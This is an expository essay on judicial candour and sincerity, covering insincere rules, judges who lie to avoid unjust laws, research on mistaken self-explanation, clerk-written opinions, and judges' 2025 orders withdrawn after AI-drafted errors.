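Gilbert's main example is a factory that wants to emit as much pollution as it can. The government caps emissions at 50 units and may fine the factory $1 for every unit above the cap, but it spends $10 each time it enforces the law. Gilbert assumes that it enforces only if the fine exceeds this cost. The factory can therefore emit 60 units without being fined, because the $10 fine would only equal the cost of enforcement. To limit emissions to 50 units, the government should have announced a cap of 40, which the factory would also have exceeded by 10.

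In general, let *r* be the level of emissions the government wants, *e* the cost of enforcement and *m* the fine per unit. The factory will exceed any cap by *e*/*m* units, so the government gets what it wants by setting

> cap = *r* − *e*/*m*

If the fine were $10 per unit, the factory would exceed the cap by only one unit, and the government would have little need for an insincere rule. Gilbert expects rule-makers to use insincere rules where law, politics or morals prevent very large penalties.

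Under a cap of 40, the factory stops at 50 even if it knows exactly what the government wants, so the government doesn't need to deceive anyone. But deception can add to the effect. Suppose the government cannot fine the factory and can only get an injunction, a court order that makes the factory cut its emissions to a cap of 50. In Gilbert's example, a government that wants 50 will enforce the cap readily, so the factory emits only 55. A government that privately prefers 60 is less keen to enforce, because an injunction would push emissions 10 units below the level it wants. The factory could then emit 70 without triggering enforcement. The second government therefore does better to pose as the first. If the factory believes it, emissions will be 55, which is 5 units from the government's real target, instead of 70, which is 10 units away.

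Gilbert thinks judges have a similar incentive. Most courts depend on the executive to enforce their decisions, and higher courts cannot review everything lower courts do. For example, a statute might require the police to bring an arrested person before a judge "promptly", and a state's highest court might take that to mean within 48 hours. If the judges know that hardly anyone sues over a short delay and that police departments run about a day over any limit, they could write that "promptly" means 24 hours. Most people would then see a judge within 48. On Gilbert's argument, the judges may be more faithful to the statute this way than if they stated their real view, because the police would do what the statute requires.

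Gilbert admits that insincere rules give people a false idea of what the rule-maker wants. He grants that they are in a sense dishonest, may have bad consequences, and are open to the objection that dishonesty is wrong whatever it achieves. Voters who see only the text of an overly strict law cannot tell whether the lawmaker made it too strict by mistake or on purpose. Gilbert thinks the drawbacks may be particularly serious for judges, and that any gain in a court's legitimacy may be limited to people who know the law and see how others behave under it. He concludes only that insincere rules "may not be so bad".

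The arrest example raises two further problems. A police department that follows the ruling exactly must pay for extra night staff that the judges do not think the statute requires. A man held for 30 hours may also sue the police. The judges must then either award him damages for a delay they consider lawful or admit that they did not mean what they wrote. *Insincere Evidence* (Gilbert and Sullivan 2019) compares a lowered speed limit to adding 10 miles per hour to the reading on every radar gun. A driver fined because of a doctored reading would have an obvious complaint, and the police department has much the same one.

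Speed limits are also a poor model for judicial opinions. A legislature that sets a limit of 45 gives an order and makes no claim about what it believes, whereas judges who interpret a statute assert that it means something, and under S1 they are insincere if they think it means something else. They could avoid this by announcing that they read "promptly" as 48 hours but will enforce a limit of 24 to leave a margin. The penalties would still work, because their effect does not depend on deception. Courts arguably did something similar when they required police to give suspects the *Miranda* warnings. Gilbert notes that some scholars think the Constitution does not itself require the warnings and that courts added them to protect a right it does contain.

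The judges might not want to make that announcement because they have no authority to shorten a period that the legislature set. Goldsworthy doubts that judges can have a legal authority they dare not claim in public. If he is right, the court should not impose the 24-hour limit secretly either.

Judges may have an honest way to get some of the same compliance. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a state fails to enforce a precise rule, people learn fairly clearly how far they can break it. When it fails to enforce a vague standard, they learn less, and the uncertainty may lead them to comply. The court could therefore leave "promptly" undefined, but a prisoner would then find it harder to know when the police had held him too long.

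Calabresi suggested a related use of overstatement in constitutional law. Gilbert quotes his view that "technically incorrect" language can sometimes bring people closer to the result they want. If they say that the state may never regulate religion, but occasionally let it do so, they will probably allow less regulation than if they admit from the start that it may. This psychological claim is plausible. But when a religious group loses under an exception the court will not acknowledge, its lawyer has no test to argue about and can say only that the rule has no exceptions, though everyone in the courtroom knows it does.

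### Laws too unjust to apply

The case for deception is strongest when the law is gravely unjust. David Shapiro imagined a statute that discriminates by race, in a place whose constitution gives a judge no honest ground for striking it down. Schwartzman, citing Robert Cover's book on American judges and slavery, says a judge in this position can apply the law faithfully, reject it openly, resign, or subvert it by lying about what it requires.

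Suppose a federal judge in the 1850s thinks slavery is a crime. A slaveholder brings a claim under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and his papers are in order. The judge could pretend to find a fatal defect in them.

| The judge's choice | What probably happens to the man who escaped | What the judge tells the public |
|---|---|---|
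| Apply the law | He goes back to slavery | What the judge thinks the law requires |
| Reject it openly | He goes free, unless another court reverses the decision | That the judge refuses to apply the law |
| Resign | Another judge sends him back | Perhaps why the judge resigned |
| Subvert it | He goes free if nobody exposes the pretence | Something false about the papers |

Open refusal is the most admirable choice if it works, but other officials may then undo the decision and remove the judge. A judge who resigns avoids taking part in the injustice but does not help the victim. Goldsworthy attributes this criticism of resignation to Paul Butler, and treats subterfuge as the remaining option if the others would not prevent the injustice. Butler's article, *When Judges Lie (and When They Should)* (2007), argues that judges should sometimes lie to avoid extreme injustice.

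The judge who invents a defect in the papers has a good moral reason for freeing the man, because nobody can own a person. But Schwartzman holds that judges must show that their decisions are legally justified, and the Act requires the man's return. The judge therefore undermines the value of legal justification, and must weigh that loss against the man's right to be free. He also violates PJS, because he publishes a reason he does not believe and hides his real one from the public, including the officials who would reverse him. The slaveholder is denied a true explanation too, though this hardly seems a serious wrong. Schwartzman says that a judge who lies in such a case must conclude that the people affected are not owed a justification, or that the system is too immoral for anyone to give them one. He thinks judges in most constitutional democracies should rarely reach either conclusion.

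Fallon agrees with David Shapiro that a judge should make spurious legal arguments against the discriminatory statute, but only if the lie would prevent a very grave injustice that the judge has no other way to prevent.

Fallon's real examples come from the Jim Crow era, when Southern states enforced segregation. Black defendants, some facing execution, claimed that the states had violated their federal rights. In some cases the state courts refused to consider those claims, citing state rules of procedure. The Supreme Court ordinarily cannot review a decision that rests on state law, but it sometimes did so anyway, on jurisdictional grounds that Fallon considers dubious. In *Reece v. Georgia* (1955), the state argued that a defendant had waited too long to allege discrimination in the selection of the grand jury. In *Douglas v. Alabama* (1965), a state court held that a defendant had given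 up his rights by not repeating his objection after every question to a witness. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Henry Hart, a leading scholar of the federal courts, said of one case in which the Court had stretched the law that "sometimes, you just have to do the right thing."

The Justices may not have had to lie in these cases. They could sincerely believe that a duty to object after every question was too petty to defeat a constitutional right. If they suspected that state judges were using procedure to cover racial bias, they also had a second sincere reason to intervene, which they could have published. They may have left it out because it would have accused the state judges of racism, much as Warren avoided accusations in *Brown*. They would have been insincere only if they thought the jurisdictional grounds they published were not good enough.

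English judges have a long history of stretching the law to avoid harsh punishments. Goldsworthy gives the example of a law that prescribed death for every felony. Only church courts could try clerics, so judges treated anyone who could read a psalm as a cleric, and later extended this to illiterate people who could recite one. Nobody who watched an illiterate thief recite a psalm can have believed he was a cleric, so this was a transparent pretence rather than a lie. Later judges invented technicalities to evade the many statutes that imposed the death penalty in the late eighteenth century.

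Stretching a statute can also hurt a defendant. In *R v R*, reported in 1992, the House of Lords held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife. When Parliament legislated on the subject fourteen years earlier, it had meant to keep the traditional rule that marriage implied consent. Nick Barber, whom Goldsworthy cites, says that the judges in effect amended the statute retrospectively while presenting their decision as ordinary interpretation. The old rule was indefensible, but on Barber's account the defendant became guilty of something that had not been a crime when he did it.

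Judges have also bent the law to protect themselves. India's constitution required the president to consult the chief justice before appointing new members of the Supreme Court. The Court held that the president had to follow the chief justice's advice, and later that the chief justice had to consult four senior colleagues before giving it. Goldsworthy thinks the text plainly did not mean this, but he also thinks the judges may have been morally justified if politicians were about to fill the bench with cronies. Judges who enlarge their court's power have more reason than usual to distrust their own estimate of the danger.

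### When other duties outweigh candor

David Shapiro described the judge who faces the discriminatory statute as torn between a legal duty and a moral one. Fallon thinks this is incomplete because the duty of candor is also moral. He suggests that it may be a *pro tanto* obligation, which binds unless something weightier overrides it. On this view, a judge who rightly lies about a racist statute still has a moral reason not to lie. She should therefore look first for an honest way to prevent the injustice, and say nothing false unless she needs to.

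The legal duty of candor may have exceptions too. Fallon compares it with judges' duty to be impartial. Under an old doctrine of necessity, judges with a personal interest in a case may still hear it if no disinterested judge exists. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine when it decided a dispute over judges' salaries. The duty to be impartial gives way in such cases to a more urgent legal need, and Fallon sees no reason in principle why the duty of candor could not also give way.

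Fallon finds a possible example in the work of Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar who wrote in the early 1960s that the Supreme Court should sometimes avoid a constitutional question for prudential reasons. On Fallon's reading, Bickel feared that if the Court had condemned segregation much earlier than 1954, resistance would have defeated the ruling, and that upholding segregation would have given it the Court's approval. On this view, the Court did best to decide nothing until the time was right, even if it had to twist the rules of jurisdiction to do so. Fallon is inclined to accept this, but he adds that those rules often give courts real discretion to turn cases away, in which case they don't need to pretend.

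Fallon would keep the exception narrow. He leans towards excusing Justice Reed's silent vote in *Brown*, but he would find no legal excuse for an appeals judge who, expecting a dissent to provoke her colleagues into stating their holding more strongly, joins an opinion she rejects. She might have good moral reasons for joining, but a legal duty would mean little if judges could set it aside whenever they foresaw some benefit.

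The philosopher Jeffrey Brand-Ballard would allow far more, arguing that judges should depart from the law covertly to avoid moderate as well as extreme injustice. Goldsworthy objects that people disagree about what is just, and that law can settle their disputes only if officials apply it even when they dislike the result. He sees no evidence that judges are better than anyone else at moral judgment or at predicting consequences. He adds that most people would not want judges privately considering how much deception they can get away with.

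Goldsworthy nonetheless stops short of an absolute ban, permitting covert lawbreaking only in very extreme cases. Judges have used subterfuge in a small number of cases for centuries, and the rule of law has not collapsed. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought the public admired a willingness to strain the law more than devotion to it. Goldsworthy wonders whether he is becoming a "faint-hearted legalist".

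If the Indian judges were right to lie about their constitution, a law professor who exposed them might bring back the danger they had averted, so perhaps he should keep quiet or even defend their reasoning. Goldsworthy worries that scholars would then have to decide whether they liked a result before they could criticize the argument for it. He answers that they can keep assuming that judges should follow the law, and make exceptions only for extreme injustice. That limits the problem to a few cases, but in those cases students would learn the law from opinions their teachers knew to be false.

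## Judges who do not know their own reasons

The judge who was sick of the smell of onions knew that she was looking for an excuse to rule against the food truck. Suppose another judge works above the same truck and doesn't realize that the smell affects her. The statute lets her excuse a short delay, but she concludes that three days is too long, and she would swear that only the length of the delay influenced her. If the truck had sold ice cream, she would have excused the delay. She believes everything she wrote in her opinion, but it omits the real reason for her ruling, and she couldn't give that reason if the owner asked.

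Many legal realists thought judges often did not know their own reasons. They wanted judges to study their own motives and publish what they found, and most later scholars who distrusted judicial opinions have agreed.

### Candid but not introspective

In *Beyond Candor*, Altman (1990) suggests that judges should perhaps be candid but not introspective. In his terms, a candid judge is never consciously deceptive about her reasons, while an introspective judge examines her mind critically to root out error and self-deception. Altman was answering the realists and Critical Legal Studies, a left-wing movement in American law schools whose members argued that the law settles far fewer cases than judges claim.

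He starts by assuming that judges overestimate how often the law decides for them. In his example, the law settles 70 of every 100 cases, meaning that nearly all judges trying to follow it would agree on the answer, whatever their politics, but the judges think it settles 90. In the 20 cases they wrongly think it settles, they follow their own moral or political views without realizing it.

Altman then argues that this mistake makes judges more law-abiding, and he invents two judges to show how. When Houdini dislikes the result a rule requires, he looks for any argument his colleagues will tolerate, whether or not it convinces him. Hapless thinks a judge's job is to apply the rules, so he can get round a rule only by persuading himself that he is applying it. When he can't, he follows the rule. Hapless overestimates how often the law binds him, but Altman calls his belief "partially self-fulfilling"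 because it makes the law bind him more often than it otherwise would.

Introspection could weaken the belief. Altman imagines Judge A, who supports abortion rights and is trying Bob, who told his pregnant 14-year-old niece at a party to help herself to a martini. Prosecutors have charged him with serving alcohol to two minors, the niece and the fetus. Judge A convicts him on the first count and acquits him on the second, and she thinks the statute plainly settles both. Altman thinks the second count is less clear, and that her views on abortion may have kept her from noticing. If she found this out, she might publish her moral reasons for acquitting Bob. But she might instead become insincere, deciding that nobody would accept those reasons in an opinion and continuing to write that the statute settled the matter when she no longer believed it.

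Altman thinks a judge is more likely to learn only that she goes wrong in about one case in five, without learning which ones. She could not correct those cases, but she might conclude that she was bound to fail and stop trying to follow the law.

Finally, Altman thinks decisions would get worse. He expects a court full of Houdinis to be less predictable and to set aside the wrong laws. Hapless breaks a rule only when he strongly objects to the result, while Houdini does so whenever he can get away with it. Houdinis may also become more common, since judges put up with laws they dislike partly because they expect their colleagues to do the same.

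A judge who accepted this argument might lose the benefit of her mistake. Altman compares her to a couple searching the woods for their lost daughter, Anne. Another child is trapped under a tree that would normally be too heavy for them to lift. Frightened parents sometimes perform feats of strength, so the couple might free the child if they thought she was Anne, but nobody can explain this to them without destroying the effect. Altman calls this kind of justification "nontransparent". He proposes only that we stop urging judges to examine themselves, not that we deceive them.

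### The evidence for Altman's steps

The first three steps are empirical claims about how judges think and behave. The last is partly empirical, but it also depends on how much one values predictable rulings over flexible ones.

Altman's strongest evidence is for the claim that judges misunderstand their own decisions. He notes that appeals courts write as if the law dictated the result even in hard cases, and that judges have a motive to believe this, since it is unpleasant to take responsibility for a choice the law left open. He also cites a 1984 review by Vladimir Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen, who concluded that very few factors influence legal decisions, and that these are generally not the ones the decision-makers name.

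Altman has less evidence that believing in legal constraint changes what judges do. Researchers had studied judges' ideas of their role since the 1950s, and some found that these ideas may correlate with judges' decisions, but Altman calls the results inconclusive because the studies could not easily isolate one cause. He also cites opinions in which judges say they dislike a result but feel bound to reach it. In a 1981 case, for example, a Washington State judge wrote that he found the thought of hanging abhorrent but could not hold it unconstitutional for that reason alone. Altman thinks many such statements are sincere, although Houdini could also write them.

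Altman bases his claim that introspection makes judges cynical on the theory of cognitive dissonance, not on any study of judges. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their conduct falls short of their ideals, and they can relieve it by improving the conduct, seeing it in a better light or lowering the ideal. Altman fears that judges will lower the ideal, but he concedes that his estimate of the risk is intuitive and that he cannot prove his assumptions. He also doubts that the theory explains much about Supreme Court Justices in constitutional cases.

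### Heriot's reply

Some early readers of Altman's article asked whether publishing it where judges might read it would defeat his purpose. He answered in a footnote that judges are too busy for long articles on jurisprudence, and that only a sustained public attack, like the one the realists made, could change their minds.

In *Way Beyond Candor* (1991), the law professor Gail Heriot suggests another way the theory might undermine itself. She observes that Altman wants judges to treat legal rules as firm because a judge who may depart from a rule whenever it seems best will do so too often. She thinks the same is true of moral rules. Parents, for example, tell children to seek the truth, without adding that they should do so only when they judge it wise. Altman makes an exception to that moral rule to keep legal rules firm, and he bases the exception on the kind of case-by-case forecast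 he doesn't trust judges to make. By his own standard, one should set a rule aside only if following it would be very wrong, and Heriot doesn't think he has shown that it would be.

She adds that a judge who discovers that she has been unfaithful to the law may just as plausibly resolve to do better. This is her stronger point, because dissonance theory allows for either reaction and Altman has no evidence about which is more common.

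Altman could reply that a judge who knows only her rate of error cannot tell which rulings to reconsider. But the judge could still ask, before each ruling, whether she would accept the same argument from a party she liked. Heriot's appeal to the rule about truth is less decisive against advice not to press judges to introspect, since that advice involves no lie. It is stronger against a law professor who understands how judges decide and keeps quiet about it. Heriot does not accuse Altman of that and thinks he was right to publish.

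### Experiments on mistaken explanations

Psychologists have shown that people can be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by, in a supposed consumer survey, to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have.

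In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Those who saw the cold version tended to find his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, so the students found them irritating because they disliked him. A judge who dislikes a litigant may likewise find his argument weak, and sincerely believe that she dislikes him because he argues badly.

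Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause rather than by observing the actual one. These explanations are sometimes correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the judge above the food truck will cite the missed deadline whether or not it influenced her, because it is a more normal reason for losing a case than the smell of onions.

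The experiments do not show how often people make this mistake. Nisbett and Wilson say they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes their review of earlier research as selective and argues that their data do not hold up, given how an experimental setting can shape people's answers. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's 1984 argument that researchers should again treat people's reports of their thinking as a rich source of data.

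*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more recent objection, that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings and judged the last pair the best without knowing that its position had swayed her. Similarly, a judge might know which arguments she considered and accepted, but not what made one of them attractive.

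People will also defend choices they never made. In the first experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice, but in three trials they used a card trick to swap in the rejected one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped faces did not differ significantly from those they gave for real choices on measures such as certainty and emotionality.

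Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are so unaware. They tested 64 participants on a computer, swapped eight choices in a series of 30 and measured their pupils. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, and some later reported on a questionnaire that they had noticed a swap and kept quiet. They answered it after the researchers had explained the trick, so a few may have claimed to notice in hindsight. Those who did notice and still explained the false choice were not mistaken about themselves. By Schwartzman's definition, they were insincere if they presented the reasons as their own.

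None of these experiments tested judges, who have weeks to think and must answer opposing arguments. The extra time may help a judge find a better reason for her ruling without helping her notice a personal dislike that influenced it.

### Three standards for a mistaken judge

Schwartzman's definition of sincerity depends on what a speaker thinks she believes, so the judge who doesn't know about the onions is sincere. Schwartzman adds that a speaker can therefore be insincere while saying what she really believes. Suppose a judge thinks she considers the delay trivial but writes that it is serious. Even if she believes deep down that it is serious, she is insincere because she meant to misrepresent her view.

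The judge above the food truck makes a different mistake. She knows she believes the delay justifies her ruling, and is wrong only about what led her to rule that way.

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire described a more demanding ideal of sincerity in 1971, which Schwartzman quotes as "undividedness or singleness of mind". A person holds a belief sincerely only if she has no reservation, confusion or inner conflict about it, and she must keep watching for inconsistencies among her thoughts, attitudes and dispositions. The judge above the food truck probably fails, because her readiness to forgive other late filers conflicts with her professed view of deadlines.

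Hampshire's ideal has two drawbacks as a duty for judges. A judge who decides a close case with misgivings would fail it even if she described those misgivings frankly, while a dogmatic colleague who had never doubted anything might pass. It also requires the introspection that Altman fears, and if Nisbett and Wilson are right, a judge who watched herself closely might only find further explanations that merely sound plausible.

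She meets Fallon's minimum standard because she believes her arguments and has made an honest effort to explain them to her readers. The standard doesn't require her to find out why the deadline struck her as decisive.

Her situation changes if her clerk points out that she has excused every other late filing that year. She might refuse to think about it and still believe what she writes, which is enough for Schwartzman. She would fall short of Fallon's ideal, which includes asking hard questions, though perhaps not of his obligation. Altman's general advice seems to favour not pressing her to reflect, but his reasons are weak here because she knows which ruling is in doubt and can compare it with the others before she signs. Altman also allows that judges should sometimes be more introspective, and this looks like such a case.

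Critics who demand a judge's "real reasons" may want a correct account of what caused her decision, or they may want reasons that she believes. No judge can be sure of giving a correct causal account, and an honest one may get it wrong without knowing. But she can give reasons she believes, because she can ask herself whether an argument convinces her. A duty of sincerity can reasonably require her to believe the reasons she states, but not to identify correctly what caused her decision. It also gives her a reason to write that the deadline is sufficient, and not that it was the only thing that influenced her.

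Other people are often better placed to find the hidden cause. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by comparing the choices of 52 shoppers, none of whom had noticed it. A lawyer who compared the judge's rulings on late filings could find in an afternoon that only the food truck had lost.

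## Whether an opinion can justify a decision its author does not believe in

If a judge excuses every late filing except a food truck owner's, that is evidence about the judge, but it doesn't show that the owner filed on time or that the law required the judge to excuse the delay. Some philosophers of law conclude that a judge's state of mind has no bearing on whether her decision is justified, even if she knows that she doesn't believe the reasons in her opinion.

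### The same opinion from two judges

Schwartzman quotes Martin Golding, who held that a decision is as justifiable as its reasoning is good. Golding thought that if a judge did not sincerely hold the reasons she gives, this would be unfortunate but, in an important respect, "irrelevant to the justifiability of the decision".

Suppose two judges decide identical cases and publish the same opinion, word for word, but only one of them believes it. Any flaw in one opinion's argument is also in the other's. It therefore seems odd to say that the court has justified its use of force against one losing party but not against the other.

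Richard Wasserstrom gave this view a wider basis in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) by separating how a person reaches a conclusion from how she justifies it. He imagined a scientist who claims to have found a vaccine against cancer by writing 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. That is a ridiculous way to choose a vaccine, but trials can still determine whether it works. Likewise, a judge may arrive at a ruling through a hunch or a dislike of onions, and the ruling may still pass every test of legal argument.

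Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, writes that Wasserstrom hoped to settle the quarrel between the legal realists and the formalists, who presented judging as deduction from rules. Wasserstrom thought the realists had described how judges reach decisions and the formalists how they justify them. Silveira finds a similar separation in the work of Joseph Raz, who thought it enough that a person does what a norm requires, even by chance. By that standard, the judge who decided the food truck case by tossing a coin did nothing wrong if the coin gave the right result.

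The comparison with a vaccine fails at the testing stage. A trial shows whether patients fall ill, whatever the scientist thinks, but people can test a legal argument only by judging whether it is good, and the judge is the first to do so. Wasserstrom expected her to make that check before she announced a decision. A judge who publishes an argument she rejects is therefore offering a justification that has already failed her own test.

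Golding could answer that her test may have been wrong and that other people will repeat it. Her disbelief is some evidence against the argument, as Schwartzman replied, but an argument can be sound even if its author rejects it. If the argument is sound, Golding seems right that the decision is justifiable, but it doesn't follow that the judge has justified it. Re (2024) writes in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that the issue is at least partly whether the deciding court has justified its decision, not whether anyone could. If a judge made a ruling for no reason and a law professor found an excellent argument for it the next day, we would not credit the judge with that argument.

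Golding's standard is also hard to apply when competent readers disagree about how good the reasoning is. As Silveira reads him, Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases people should ask whether the decision-maker reached her decision responsibly. Whether she did depends on how she thought about the case.

### What appeal courts review

Appeal courts mostly behave as if Golding were right. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* recounts the English case of *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, in which a trial judge wrote 29 pages but did not explain why he preferred the defendants' expert evidence to the plaintiffs'. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, although the judge may have had an excellent reason in mind.

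Lord Phillips later remarked that *Flannery* had inspired a cottage industry of appeals over inadequate reasons. In 2002 his court encouraged trial judges whose reasons were inadequate to supply further ones when the losing party seeks permission to appeal. A judge who does this may be recalling what persuaded him or working it out for the first time, and the appeal court usually cannot tell which.

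American appeals courts can uphold a correct judgment on any ground that the record supports, even if the trial judge relied on a bad one. This makes sense if the court only needs to decide who should have won. But an appeals court that substitutes a better ground also publishes it, and other judges will then apply it to people who were not part of the case.

### The problem of the next case

Suppose a school expels a student for mocking the principal in a post she wrote at home, and she takes the school to her state's highest court. The judges think schools have no business punishing what students write at home, but they expect an outcry if they say so. So they write that the school gave her only one day's notice of her disciplinary hearing and that the law requires more, though they privately think one day was plenty.

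A second school then expels a boy for a similar post after giving him a week's notice. The trial judge reads the opinion carefully, sees nothing wrong with the notice and upholds the expulsion, which the high court would consider unlawful. A third school gives a day's notice to a boy who brought a knife to class. Another trial judge, who has read the opinion just as carefully, orders the school to take him back, which the high court would consider absurd.

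A follower of Golding might say that this is the high court's own fault for not following its opinion. If the argument about notice is sound, the boy with the knife should get a new hearing, and the boy with the post can ask the courts to rule on free speech. That is a fair answer if the judges will apply the notice rule even when they dislike the result, but they have little reason to, since they never believed in it. If they drop it at the first opportunity, schools will have rewritten their procedures to follow a rule the court no longer applies.

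A ground that did not produce the decision can still guide lower courts well enough, though perhaps incompletely, provided the judges believe it. Suppose the judges in the example voted for the student because of her right to free speech, but really did think one day's notice was too short. They would apply the notice rule again, so the boy with the knife would get the hearing they think the law owes him. Trial judges would lack guidance only on speech.

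### Agencies must give their own reasons

US administrative law, which governs federal agencies, departs from Golding's view. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The commission relied on court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Court held that it could uphold the order only on the grounds the commission had invoked, even if other grounds might have supported it. The commission then reached the same result again, citing its own experience and the aims of the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

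In the 1943 case, the Court acknowledged that it treats lower courts differently and would affirm a judge who reached the right result for a wrong reason. It explained that Congress had given certain policy choices to the commission, and that a court supplying its own reason would be making the choice itself. For similar reasons, courts reject explanations that an agency's lawyers devise during litigation. In 2020 the Supreme Court also declined to consider a memorandum that a new head of the Department of Homeland Security wrote nine months after the department decided to end protection for immigrants who had arrived as children.

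This explanation is a problem for Golding even in the case of judges. Anybody can supply the argument for a result the law dictates, but when the law gives someone a choice, as it does the judge who may excuse a short delay, a good argument from someone else shows only that the law allowed her choice.

*Chenery* requires an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it gave when it acted, but those reasons can be false. The Court dealt with that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records and officials' testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

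Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. He still sent the decision back because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the administration then dropped the question. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it "questions the sincerity of the agency's otherwise adequate rationale".

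Thomas's description shows how far the ruling departs from Golding's view that an adequate rationale is enough. The ruling may also require more than PJS′, which requires only that a judge believe her published reasons are sufficient. Ross could have believed that better voting rights enforcement was a sufficient reason for the question, even if he wanted the question for another purpose. Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated motives as well as stated ones, but he objected that the voting rights explanation did not seem to account for Ross's decision at all.

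Litigants could hardly prove that a judge did not believe the reasons in an opinion. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the Supreme Court wrote that a judgment "ought never to be overthrown or limited by the oral testimony of a judge" about what he had in mind. In 1941 the Court cited judges' immunity from such questions as a reason to protect agency heads too, but courts now allow some questioning of officials after a strong showing of bad faith.

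There are decent reasons for the rule against questioning judges about their decisions. Many losing parties would like to cross-examine the judge who ruled against them, and a judge who expected this might decide more timidly. But the rule only limits how people may prove insincerity. The result is strange, because courts check whether an agency's reasons are its own, but judges' reasons get less of that scrutiny even though they do more to make the law.

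### Opinions that clerks write

The demand that a judge give her own reasons is harder to interpret when someone else wrote them. Re says that law clerks "ghostwrite" the vast majority of American judicial opinions. He compares the judge to a master painter who directs his apprentices' work and signs it. He calls such drafts "ratified rationalizations", justifications that someone else writes and the judge officially adopts.

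None of this makes an opinion insincere, since S1 does not require a speaker to have written the words herself. A judge who reads her clerk's draft, finds that it expresses what she thinks and issues it as her own is as sincere as one who wrote every line. If she signs it without reading it, she may be neither sincere nor insincere about much of its contents because, like the person who mixed up Justices X and Y, she did not mean to assert them. She still fails PJS if she has no belief about whether the stated reasons are sufficient.

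Delegating a draft also removes a check on the judge's thinking. Posner maintains that opinion writing "obviously cannot be divorced from decision making", although Wasserstrom's distinction can suggest that a judge first decides and then writes. The California judge Roger Traynor, whom Re quotes, had found no better test for the solution of a case than writing it out, "which is thinking at its hardest." Judges sometimes report that an opinion "will not write", and change their minds. If a clerk is writing, the judge depends on him to notice the difficulty and tell her. A good clerk will, and may also argue with her.

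Sometimes a lawyer for one side drafts the judge's findings. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge told the parties that a woman had proved sex discrimination in a city's hiring, and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy the winner's proposed findings word for word, but held that even copied findings are the trial court's own. It saw no reason to doubt that the findings here represented the judge's considered conclusions, because he had stated the basis of his decision before the lawyer wrote anything, had let the city object to the draft, and had revised it before issuing his findings.

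### Drafts from a language model

Re divides a ruling into its rule, its result and its opinion. A judge can produce each part alone, get advice on it from an AI tool, or delegate it. In a mild example of such help, Lord Justice Colin Birss of the English Court of Appeal said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the paragraph in his judgment. He said he knew the answer because he had been about to write the same thing himself.

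A judge who picks the winner, then gives a language model the file and asks for reasons, is asking for something close to the winner's brief. Unlike the judge in *Anderson*, she may not have told anyone the basis of her decision, and nobody will object to the draft before she signs it. Re expects fewer opinions to prove impossible to write in these conditions, because the tool can write something plausible even for a weak position. He adds that a judge who acts out of bias could use it to better hide her real reason.

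Re also imagines a court that uses AI to attach explanations to its many unexplained rulings, such as one-line denials of appeals. But he warns that the explanation might be unrelated to the actual basis of the decision. The losing party could then be worse off than with no explanation, because she would wrongly think she knew why she lost.

If opinions become easy to draft, the case for ignoring sincerity may also weaken. Re suggests that almost every contested case could come with two equally plausible opinions, one for each side, and that people might then stop reading opinions to find out which side is right. Golding could fairly reply that a plausible argument is not always sound, but readers who can't tell which argument is sound will want to know whether a competent person weighed both opinions and was persuaded by one.

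### The withdrawn orders of 2025

Two federal trial judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew error-filled orders in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that both admitted their staff had drafted the orders with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people unconnected to the case. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*, both judges said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review.

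Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools and universities. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as "a foundational drafting assistant", in Wingate's words. After the state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order, Wingate replaced it with a corrected one that reached the same result, and he later issued a longer-lasting injunction. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), he maintained that the errors were "clerical" and had not affected his reasoning.

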